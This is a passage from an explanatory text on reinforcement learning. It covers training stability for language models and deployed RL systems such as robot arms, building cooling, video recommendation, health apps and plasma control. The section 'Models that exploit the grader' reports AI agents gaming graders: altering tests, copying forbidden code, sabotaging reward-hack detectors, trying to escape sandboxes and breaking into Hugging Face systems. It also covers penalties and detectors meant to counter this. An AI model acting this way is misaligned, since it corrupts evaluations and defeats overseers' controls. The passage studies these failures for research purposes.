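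Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference model so that the penalty for moving away from it didn't stop progress. On logic puzzles, first-attempt success rose by 54.8 points. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed in every attempt. But on several mathematics benchmarks, where the original was already strong, success over many attempts stayed the same or fell.

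Lifan Yuan and colleagues used artificial string functions to control what the model had seen before. After the model had learned individual functions, they used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in succession, and it also improved at combinations of more than two. Training on single functions alone didn't have this effect. This suggests how both sides can be right. If a solution requires three steps that each have a probability of 1%, the model finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on other problems rewards each step separately and raises its probability to 50%, the model finds the solution about once in eight attempts. Training has only made familiar steps more likely, but the model can now find a complete solution that it would almost never have found before.

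In 2026, Verma took the sceptical side in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The failed bug-repair runs don't settle the matter. Both views predict that a model that almost never succeeds won't learn, because the algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce.

A stronger model can supply the missing information. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards those of a teacher reading the same text:

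loss = Σₜ Σₓ π(x) log [π(x) / π_teacher(x)]

where x runs over the possible tokens at position t. The student gets a signal even when its whole answer is wrong. The teacher must be able to solve the task, or the student learns its mistakes. The evidence from Verma is slight, because the one completed test used school mathematics the student had nearly mastered, and its gain of about one percentage point wasn't statistically significant.

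### Training data from a slightly different model

GRPO has no value network and doesn't bootstrap, so it avoids the deadly triad. It is meant to be on-policy, with the model learning from answers it has just written, but in practice the answers often come from a slightly different policy.

One cause of off-policy data is the delay between generating answers and training on them. Writing long answers takes much longer than scoring them, so developers generate a large batch and use it for several updates. By the last update, the answers come from an older version of the model. Asynchronous systems also keep generating answers with old parameters while training continues. Wei Fu and colleagues reported in 2025 that such a system trained up to 2.77 times as fast as a synchronous one on the same number of processors, with equal or better final performance. They limited how old the data could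 be and changed the objective to account for its age.

The usual protection is a clipped importance ratio. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The algorithm maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip keeps ρ within the given limits and ε is usually 0.2. If a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.5, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.6.

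This limit also makes exploration harder. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, whereas one at 0.9 cannot reach its limit of 1.08. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which improved its AIME score from 36% to 38%.

The clip doesn't limit large ratios when A is negative. Suppose a token in a wrong answer had a probability of 0.01 when the model wrote it, and later updates on other answers have raised it to 0.1. Then ρ is 10 and A is negative, so the minimum is 10A, and the token counts ten times as much as usual.

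The second cause is that developers generally use one program to generate text quickly and another to calculate the training updates. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token, because they add numbers in different orders and computers round after each operation. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, a tiny difference can change which subnetworks process the token.

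These differences add up over long answers. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two programs' token probabilities varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.01, then its sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 1. The probabilities the two programs assign to the whole answer would then typically differ by a factor of around 2.7. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the typical factor would be around 150.

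Ordinary clipping can miss this mismatch entirely. Many systems use the training program to recalculate the probabilities under the old model, so at the first update both halves of ρ come from the same program and ρ is exactly 1. Feng Yao and colleagues proposed an additional weight in 2025:

w = min( π_train / π_generate, C )

Here both probabilities belong to the old model, and C is a cap such as 2. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.01, a cap of 2 gives the token a weight of 2 instead of 10. Capping the ratio lowers the variance but adds bias, as it does with hospital records.

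Clipping also stops tokens beyond its limit from contributing to the update, while truncation keeps them with a limited weight. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found that clipping dropped rare but important words such as "however" and "wait", which often begin a correction. It switched to truncated weights.

Correcting each token separately still leaves an error, because the current model would reach different partial answers. Multiplying the token ratios over the whole answer would correct this, but the products vary enormously. The Qwen team at Alibaba uses a compromise called GSPO, which takes the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. If 100 tokens each have a ratio of 1.02, the product is 7.2 and the geometric mean is 1.02. The geometric mean prevents a few tokens from dominating, but it is not the exact importance weight.

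Several teams have measured what the mismatch does:

- Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. In a training run without any correction, the reward eventually collapsed. It remained stable with importance ratios, and also when the two programs produced exactly the same probabilities.
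- MiniMax traced a training run that had stopped improving to rounding in the model's last layer. More precise arithmetic there raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99.
- Penghui Qi and colleagues replaced the common BF16 number format with FP16, which has steps eight times finer. Several algorithms that had been unstable then trained steadily.

In Verma's tests on a mixture-of-experts model, training reward peaked at 0.617 with GSPO and at −0.951 with ordinary GRPO, which collapsed. Another combination of stabilisers improved fastest on held-out tasks, so the best method depended on the measure. These are one author's own runs. The result on exact agreement isolates the cause more clearly, because that experiment removed only the mismatch and kept the same algorithm.

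### Partial credit for looking busy

When most groups contain only failures, a designer may give partial credit so that the scores differ and the algorithm has something to learn from. Verma did this in the bug-repair runs, rewarding the length of the output, the number of commands, and changes to the code. This removed the groups of identical zeros, but it taught the model to edit more files and run more tests without repairing more bugs. The final version ended with an average reward of about 0.18, slightly below its value near the start.

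Dividing by the standard deviation makes this problem worse. If four repairs fail, and three get partial credit of 0.10 while the fourth gets 0.14 for running a few more commands, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73. A correct repair that scores 1 in a group with three failures that score 0 has the same advantage, so training reinforces the failed attempt with more commands as strongly as the correct repair.

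Potential-based shaping would have avoided the distortion but would not have helped. It adds the same total to every complete attempt at a task, and subtracting the group mean removes this constant, so the advantages don't change. If a method scores only complete attempts, partial credit can distinguish between failed attempts only by rewarding some more than others, so the designer has to know which failures are closer to success.

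A safer rule, which Verma recommends for a model that answers questions by searching, is to reward good working habits only when the final answer is correct. But almost no attempts at the bug-repair task were correct, so under this rule almost all of them would again have received the same reward of zero.

### Models that exploit the grader

Reward hacking by language models often involves the grader. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that changed the tests or scoring code during evaluations and others that used a search tool to look up benchmark answers.

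Reward hacking also happens in commercial training. In a 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and the grader gave it a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had become more common over several training runs. In most cases, the models found answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Cheating is difficult to define because developers often want an agent to find a shortcut.

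In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic tested what else a model learns from such rewards. It first gave a model documents describing ways to exploit graders, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process that were known to be exploitable. Once the model exploited the grader in more than 2% of attempts, its scores for misaligned behaviour rose on all six evaluations. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. In a comparison run that penalised cheating, the misalignment scores didn't rise.

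The comparison is good evidence that the rewarded cheating caused the wider change. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had chosen exploitable tasks and taught the model about the exploits beforehand.

Another Anthropic study in August 2026 found a similar effect in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks with known loopholes learned to exploit them, and later tried to leave an isolated environment and obtain login credentials in simulations. The Romanian news site Financiarul reports that in one exercise the model attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. Exame cautions that the study deliberately created conditions for this behaviour, so it doesn't show that agents in normal use look for ways to cheat.

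### Penalties, filters and permission

The simplest remedy is to detect cheating and penalise it. Researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that checked its code. Before training, it cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps with the loophole, it cheated in about 79%, while the rate was close to zero after the same training without the loophole.

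With a perfect detector, penalising every cheating answer kept the cheating rate near zero, and excluding such answers from the updates kept it at 0.9%. Exclusion was slightly less effective because the model still received rewards for correct answers that also replaced the checking function, which reinforced the habit.

With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, one of three runs with penalties ended in widespread cheating. A correct answer earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for the right format, and the penalty was 3. A cheating answer therefore earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, or on average

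0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure that the detector didn't flag earned 0.5, so cheating remained the better option on problems the model couldn't solve. If the detector catches cheating with probability d and never flags honest answers, the penalty has to exceed 3/d to make cheating the worse option. For a detector that catches 90% of cheating, the penalty has to exceed 3.33 points.

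A detector that read the model's internal activations was only about 80% accurate during training, yet all three runs that used it as a penalty ended without cheating, so accuracy alone didn't determine the result. In runs where cheating did spread, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. The models may have learned to write answers that the detectors misjudged, but there were too few runs to be sure.

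*HACKTRACE* (2026) also found that penalty size mattered, using two other detectors. Under a weak penalty, a cheating answer that passed kept a reward of 0.56 or 0.66, depending on the detector, compared with about −0.08 for a failed attempt. Under a much stronger penalty, the share of cheating answers fell to 0.3% with one detector and 1.2% with the other. At that strength, the second detector also deducted an average of 2 points from honest answers, but the difference in honest success, 26.0% against 23.6%, could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that a deduction shared by all the honest answers in a group largely cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean.

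Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. During training, the instructions tell the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, this reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts. In tests with Qwen3-4B, the amount of cheating that remained after the permission was removed varied greatly from run to run. The method may therefore limit what a model learns from cheating without reliably stopping it from cheating.

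A grader can make cheating worth trying even when no loophole works. In July 2026, during an evaluation rather than training, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while searching for answers to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, by Doan and Anderson, reports that the test's creators had expected shortcuts and included a way to detect them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Financiarul reports an analysis of the scoring by Brad Knox, who also led the review of driving rewards, and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve a task received the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so even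 a 1% chance of cheating undetected would give cheating a higher expected score than honesty. The agents nevertheless achieved "no improvement on evaluation score", according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026). Knox thinks the scoring was probably one reason for their behaviour. It could matter only if the agents had already learned to pursue scores. OpenAI infers that they had, because rewarded cheating rose during earlier training. Testing that inference would require training a comparable model without those rewards and giving it the same tasks.

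## What deployed systems show

A language model's failed attempt to repair a bug wastes some computing time, but a robot arm can bend the pins of a plug it fails to insert. Engineers have nevertheless used reinforcement learning for robot arms, cooling plants, video recommendations, health apps, fusion experiments and balloons. In each case, something limited what the learner could try, such as a person at the controls, an existing controller, a bound on probabilities or a simulator.

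### Robot arms with a person at the controls

HIL-SERL trains a robot arm on the real task while a person watches and corrects it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* to assemble a timing belt, fit parts to a computer motherboard and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The researchers also train a classifier to recognise success from camera images, and the robot earns a reward only when the classifier detects success. They avoided shaped rewards because these take a long time to design for each task.

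During training, the operator can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. A separate low-level controller limits how hard the arm can push, so that random movements do little damage. The learner keeps human data and the robot's experience in separate stores and draws half of each training batch from each, as in RLPD. If the human store holds 2,500 steps and the robot's holds 50,000, each human step is sampled 20 times as often as each robot step. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which corrections go into both stores.

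The demonstrations lead the robot to the reward, which random movements would almost never reach. But they contain few mistakes, so they rarely show how to recover from one. Corrections do show this, because they start where the robot went wrong. Off-policy learning can use both kinds of data along with the robot's own attempts. Because it estimates values instead of copying actions, the robot can also become faster than its teacher.

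After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the policies succeeded almost every time. Luo and colleagues report that these policies succeeded about twice as often as imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data and finished 1.8 times as fast.

Human corrections can also make value estimates too high. Suppose the robot moves a peg the wrong way, a person takes over, and the run succeeds 20 steps after the mistake. With a final reward of 1 and γ = 0.98, bootstrapping gives the wrong move a value of up to 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, although the robot would probably have failed without help.

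*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method meant to remove this undeserved credit. A small network trained on the demonstrations estimates how much of the task is complete, and a drop in its estimate before a person takes over marks the start of a bad stretch. PACT then compares the critic's values for the robot's action and the person's action at the takeover. If the critic gives the robot's action 0.70 and the person's 0.60, PACT subtracts 0.10 from the training target at the end of the bad stretch. The amount subtracted gets gradually smaller towards the start of the stretch, where it is 0.005.

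On five tasks, PACT's average success rate was 82.5% and HIL-SERL's was 58.0%. People supplied 32.3% of the training steps with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL. If steps were spread evenly over training time, a person controlled the arm for about 24 minutes per task with PACT and 40 with HIL-SERL. A robot that needs this much help has not learned to explore safely by itself, because it relies on the operator to recognise danger, much as it would rely on a shield or fallback policy.

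### RL-100

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also starts from human demonstrations but does most of its training offline. It first trains a policy to imitate people operating the robot. It then repeatedly runs the policy, adds the runs to a dataset and improves the policy offline, using off-policy evaluation to decide which updates to accept. It ends with a short period of online learning to remove the remaining failures.

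In seven of the eight tasks, a person pressed a key to mark success, and small penalties discouraged slow or jerky movements. In the eighth, pushing a T-shaped block into position, the reward measured the block's distance from its target pose at every step.

The average success rate was 67.8% for the stronger of two imitation methods, 91.8% after offline learning and 100% after online learning. Across all tasks, people spent 12.5 hours giving demonstrations and the robots spent about 85 hours practising. In the final tests, the robots completed all 1,000 runs successfully, including 250 in a row of folding a towel with two arms. A juice-making robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing.

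The 1,000 runs combine two versions of the policy. A slower version succeeded in all 450 runs across the eight tasks, and a faster one in all 550 runs across seven. Lei and colleagues did not test the faster version on the eighth task, removing a squeezed orange, because it handled sudden changes of position badly and they considered the test unsafe. The perfect score therefore covers only the combinations they considered safe enough to test.

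Performance fell when conditions changed. Without retraining, the policies succeeded 90% of the time on average across six changes, such as pouring water instead of nuts, and 80% of the time on towels with unfamiliar shapes. Pouring into a new container succeeded only 60% of the time, even after one to three hours of extra training.

### The same method in other laboratories

HIL-SERL became the standard comparison for later methods, so other teams have tested it many times. Their results vary enormously.

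| New method | Test runs per task | Success of new method | Success of HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReF-HIL | 60 | 91.7–100% | 0–16.7% |
| Res-HIL | 50 after each of three training runs | 88–100% | 0–100% |
| AutoSERL | 50 | 100% | 100% |

Some of the variation comes from the tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the starting position fixed when they compared AutoSERL with HIL-SERL, and measured how long each took to reach 100%. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, varied the starting position, and one of their tasks required the robot to route two flexible cables in order. The operators, the training time and how carefully the methods were tuned also differ. The low scores show that HIL-SERL's near-perfect results depend on more than the published algorithm. They don't show that it fails on these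 tasks when skilled people use it, because developers have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own.

There are also fewer independent tests than papers. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 56% for HIL-SERL and 82% for its own method, which adds training data generated by a video model. The paper shares several authors and a robot arm with the PACT study, and the HIL-SERL scores on two tasks are the same in both. ReF-HIL's 60 tests per task came from three batches of 20 with one trained policy, so they give little information about how much a second training run would differ.

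*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) tested HIL-SERL on a task in which a robot had to fit a lid into an opening by inserting one edge and then the other. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through instead, which could damage the parts. It succeeded in 84% of tests if these runs count as failures and in 100% if they count as successes. Its successful insertions took about 2 seconds, compared with 6 for the Res-HIL method. A reward that only checks whether the lid is in place would favour the shortcut of pushing it straight through.

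Several of these methods aim to reduce the work people have to do:

- Res-HIL keeps an imitation policy fixed and learns only corrections to it. It also subtracts a small penalty from the three steps before a person takes over. Without the penalty, the robot still needed help after 30 minutes on an easy peg task, which the full method mastered in eight.
- AutoSERL replaces the operator with a program. It moves the arm back when it strays more than 2 cm from a single demonstrated path, and replays part of the demonstration when the arm gets stuck. This works for tasks in which the robot brings a held object to one target.
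- Deng and colleagues found that a few training samples caused a sudden loss of variety in the robot's actions, like the entropy collapse seen in language models. Excluding these samples from policy updates raised success by 24.9% over earlier methods and reduced human intervention by 9.3% across ten tasks.

### Perfect scores and rare failures

A run of successes puts only an upper limit on the failure rate. If a robot fails with probability p and its runs are independent, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the results:

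p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

RL-100's towel-folding policy succeeded in all 250 runs, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at 1.2%. For most of its other policies, which succeeded in all 50 runs each, the limit is 5.8%. Pooling all 1,000 runs lowers the limit to 0.3%, but this applies only to the average failure rate across tasks. A factory robot that folds 1,000 boxes a day would fail three times a day at a rate of 0.3% and 58 times at 5.8%.

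Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure. RL-100 folds a box in about 41 seconds, so this test would take two weeks of uninterrupted work. The seven hours in the mall are also limited evidence of reliability, because a machine that fails once every 20 hours on average has about a 70% chance of getting through seven hours without a failure.

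More runs help only if they include the conditions that cause failures. A laboratory can repeat a task thousands of times without a child ever reaching into the workspace. A success rate also counts a dropped towel and an injured person as equal failures, so dangerous events need a separate count.

### Cooling buildings

A chiller plant supplies cold water to a building's air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes live trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane at two such plants. One served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

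The BCOOLER algorithm made a decision every five minutes, using 50 measurements to choose 12 settings, such as the target water temperature and which machines to run. The reward was the negative of the energy used. The researchers treated comfort and equipment safety as constraints because they found it very hard to get specific penalties for violations from the people who knew the plant. This made the reward unusually simple, since a meter can measure energy and nobody has to decide how much energy comfort is worth.

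BCOOLER's first training data came from the existing controller. It trained several neural networks to predict energy use and 24 constrained quantities, using recorded totals over a fixed period as targets. Since these targets contained no value estimates, errors could not spread through bootstrapping. BCOOLER retrained the networks each day on all the data, including the results of the previous day's decisions. A month of data provided only about 10,000 examples.

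At each step, BCOOLER sampled 100,000 permitted settings and discarded any that might break a constraint. For a constraint with an upper limit u, a setting passed if

predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ u

where α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the water must stay below 8 degrees. A setting with a prediction of 7.6 and an uncertainty of 0.3 passes if α is 1 but not if α is 2.

BCOOLER then usually chose the setting with the lowest pessimistic estimate of energy use, which was the prediction plus its uncertainty. Suppose one setting is predicted to use 500 kilowatts with an uncertainty of 40, and another 510 with an uncertainty of 5. With α = 1, their scores are 540 and 515, so BCOOLER picks the second. On occasional exploratory steps, it used an optimistic estimate, subtracting the uncertainty instead. The scores are then 460 and 505, so it picks the first setting, whose result would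 be more informative. In both cases, BCOOLER chose only from settings that had passed the safety check.

The building's own management system could still modify an unsafe command. Rawat explains that if no setting passed the check, control returned to the existing rules. The constraints were only as reliable as the predictions, and the engineers sometimes adjusted them by hand.

The researchers compared BCOOLER with Trane's controller by alternating between them daily, so both ran in similar weather. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use site while satisfying the constraints. These are real savings over a working industrial controller, but two sites are too few to show how much a typical building would save.

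Rawat (2026) classes the trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It is less clear whether Google's data centres have used reinforcement learning. DeepMind announced in 2018 that an automatic system was controlling cooling there and saving about 30% of the cooling energy. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) counts this system as reinforcement learning, but Rawat does not, because no public primary source establishes that it was more than predictive control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues say BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres.

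The disagreement is partly about definitions. BCOOLER predicts the results of many actions and picks the best, which resembles predictive control, but it also explores and retrains on the results, which makes it a form of reinforcement learning. The 2024 review lists other building systems, including one for sites of the telecommunications company TELUS and one that took control of a 15,000-square-metre building in Northern Europe in 2020 after training in a digital copy of the building.

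### Recommending videos

A video site has billions of logged recommendations, but they all come from earlier versions of its recommender. Suppose the old system recommended clip A 50 times as often as clip B, and viewers liked both equally. The log would contain 50 times as many successes for A, so ordinary training would reinforce A 50 times as strongly, and the new system would recommend it even more often. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described how YouTube corrected for this bias in a policy gradient method.

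At YouTube, Chen and colleagues multiplied each update by the importance ratio, which gives rarely shown clips more weight. The logs came from a mixture of older recommenders, so a separate part of the network estimated how likely those recommenders had been to show each clip. The team capped large ratios and used only the ratio for the current recommendation, which added some bias but avoided the extreme variance of a full correction.

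The site also shows several clips at once. If it draws K clips independently, a clip with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Differentiating this gives an extra factor for each update:

K(1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, the factor is about 13.8 for a clip with a probability of 0.01 and 0.08 for one with a probability of 0.3. A clip that will almost certainly appear anyway needs no promotion, so training can raise the probability of other good clips. In live tests, this correction increased viewing time by a little under 1%.

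The recommender gathered data on unfamiliar clips by filling some places with its top choices and the rest with clips sampled at random according to their probabilities. A poor recommendation usually wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time, so a site can explore far more freely than a hospital. The reward was the weaker part of the system because it came from behaviour such as watching, which is a proxy for whether people were glad they watched.

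The benefits of exploration are hard to measure. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, report that ordinary live experiments often show no effect on engagement or a negative one. One reason is that both groups benefit from what exploration discovers. Suppose exploration lowers the test group's viewing time by 1%, but the good new clips it finds raise viewing time by 3% in both groups, because the recommender shows them to everyone. The test group gains 2% and the comparison group gains 3%, so exploration appears to reduce viewing by 1%.

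Separating the videos as well as the viewers solves this problem. Each group of viewers sees only its own set of videos, so videos discovered by one group cannot help the other. In the example, the experiment would correctly show a gain of 2%. Su and colleagues used new experimental designs on a short-video platform with billions of users to measure how exploration enlarges the supply of good videos. They also linked this growth to users' long-term experience.

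Viewers also differ in how much novelty they want. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a live YouTube experiment in which the system estimated whether a person wanted something new or something familiar and adjusted the variety of its recommendations.

### Health apps that keep randomising

A health app can learn when a reminder helps, but each person provides little data. Researchers testing the app also want to know after the trial whether the reminders worked. An algorithm that learns during the trial can make that hard to determine because it collects more data on whichever choices have done well so far.

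Suppose a message works half the time, and the app sends it a second time only if the first attempt works. The observed success rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. It averages 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because the app stops collecting data after a failed first attempt and so can't correct the low estimate.

Trial designers can prevent this by keeping every choice partly random. In 2025, Anna Trella and colleagues described Oralytics, a trial of prompts to brush teeth. Its algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send a prompt, and the probability of sending one was always between 0.2 and 0.8. The system recorded this probability so that analysts could later weight each decision correctly.

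The bounds also keep the weights small. A prompt sent with a probability of 0.2 counts five times, whereas one sent with a probability of 0.01 would count 100 times. Because the app randomizes each prompt, hidden confounding cannot distort the comparison between prompted and unprompted moments with the same probability. However, the lower bound means that the app sends an average of at least 28 prompts over 140 decisions, even to someone they don't help.

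This protects estimates of a prompt's immediate effect, but evaluating a very different policy over all 140 decisions is still impractical because the weights multiply and can reach 5¹⁴⁰.

Julie Lauffenburger and colleagues tested the overall benefit of such a system in a trial published in 2024. They randomly assigned 60 people with poorly controlled diabetes to receive text messages or none. An algorithm chose each person's messages according to how well earlier ones had worked, and electronic pill bottles recorded whether people took their medicine. After adjustment, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1).

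The trial is good evidence that the programme as a whole helped, though the size of the benefit is very uncertain. It can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of receiving any messages, because it had no third group that received messages chosen at random. It also used bottle openings to measure whether people took their pills, but opening the bottle doesn't prove that someone swallowed the pill.

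Gazi and colleagues describe this kind of work as a cycle in which researchers run a learning algorithm, analyse its data offline, revise it and deploy it again. People have to oversee the analysis between deployments, so most decisions about rewards and safety happen outside the algorithm.

### Controllers trained in simulation

A tokamak holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and losing control of the plasma can damage the machine. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported training a tokamak controller entirely in simulation. The controller then ran on the real machine without further learning, adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, and produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas at once.

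Training in simulation removed the need for old logs and let the researchers revise the reward freely, but it made the controller depend heavily on the simulator. They varied uncertain physical quantities during training, and they shaped the reward and ended episodes early to keep the controller away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly. This is a form of pessimism about the model, but it relied on the researchers knowing where the model was weak.

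Loon, an Alphabet company, used balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could steer only by moving up or down to a height where the wind blew in the right direction. Marc Bellemare and colleagues trained a controller on simulated flights that combined past weather data with random variations in the wind. The balloon earned the full reward within 50 km of its target. Just beyond 50 km the reward dropped to 0.4, and it halved with every further 100 km. The gradual decline guides a distant balloon back, but a balloon outside the 50 km range always earns less than one inside it.

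In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, reported in 2020, the learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of the target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's existing controller. Despite this technical success, the controller went out of use when Alphabet closed Loon in 2021 because the business was not viable.

The Gran Turismo racing policy relied on similar preparation. Gazi and colleagues note that its developers trained it against varied opponents, not only copies of itself, so that unfamiliar drivers would not defeat it. The rules, controls and physics also stayed the same after training. If the plant, the weather or the users change beyond what the simulation covered, a fixed controller cannot adapt, and engineers have to update the simulator and retrain the controller.

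### Deployments that never reach print

Published deployments are a biased sample, because companies seldom write papers about projects they abandon. The real numbers are unknown, but suppose 100 teams try to deploy reinforcement learning and 20 succeed. If 16 of the successful teams publish and only four of the other 80 do, then 80% of published attempts are successes, although the true success rate is 20%.

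Selection also happens inside a project. Researchers choose tasks they expect to work, stop tests that look dangerous, and can keep adjusting a method before the final evaluation. RL-100 is unusually open about this, reporting that its juicing policy went untested. Many published failures are those of an older method in a paper about its replacement, such as HIL-SERL's 0% success rate on cable tasks.

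Clinical researchers partly address the problem of unpublished results by registering trials in advance, so outsiders can know about a trial even if its results never appear. Robot laboratories and building operators don't have a comparable practice. Until they do, published success rates can show that a method can work, but not how likely it is to work in the next factory.

The table lists how these systems dealt with each obstacle. "Reduced" means that some of the problem remained during use or training.

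| System | Harm from exploration | Misleading rewards | Data from other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL and its successors | Reduced by human takeovers and limits on force | Reduced by judging only the finished task, though shortcuts remain possible | Reduced by mixing human data with fresh experience |
| RL-100 | Reduced by starting from imitation | Reduced by having people mark success on most tasks | Reduced by cautious updates and a final online stage |
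| BCOOLER | Reduced by constraints and the existing controller | Reduced by metering energy and limiting other harms separately | Reduced by daily retraining without bootstrapping |
| YouTube | Reduced by randomising only some recommendations | Not solved, because behaviour stands in for satisfaction | Reduced by capped importance ratios |
| Health apps | Reduced by low-risk messages and limits on their frequency | Reduced by measuring behaviour directly | Solved for immediate effects by recording random choices |
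| Tokamak and balloon controllers | Avoided by learning in simulation | Reduced by revising rewards before deployment | Avoided by generating new data in simulation |
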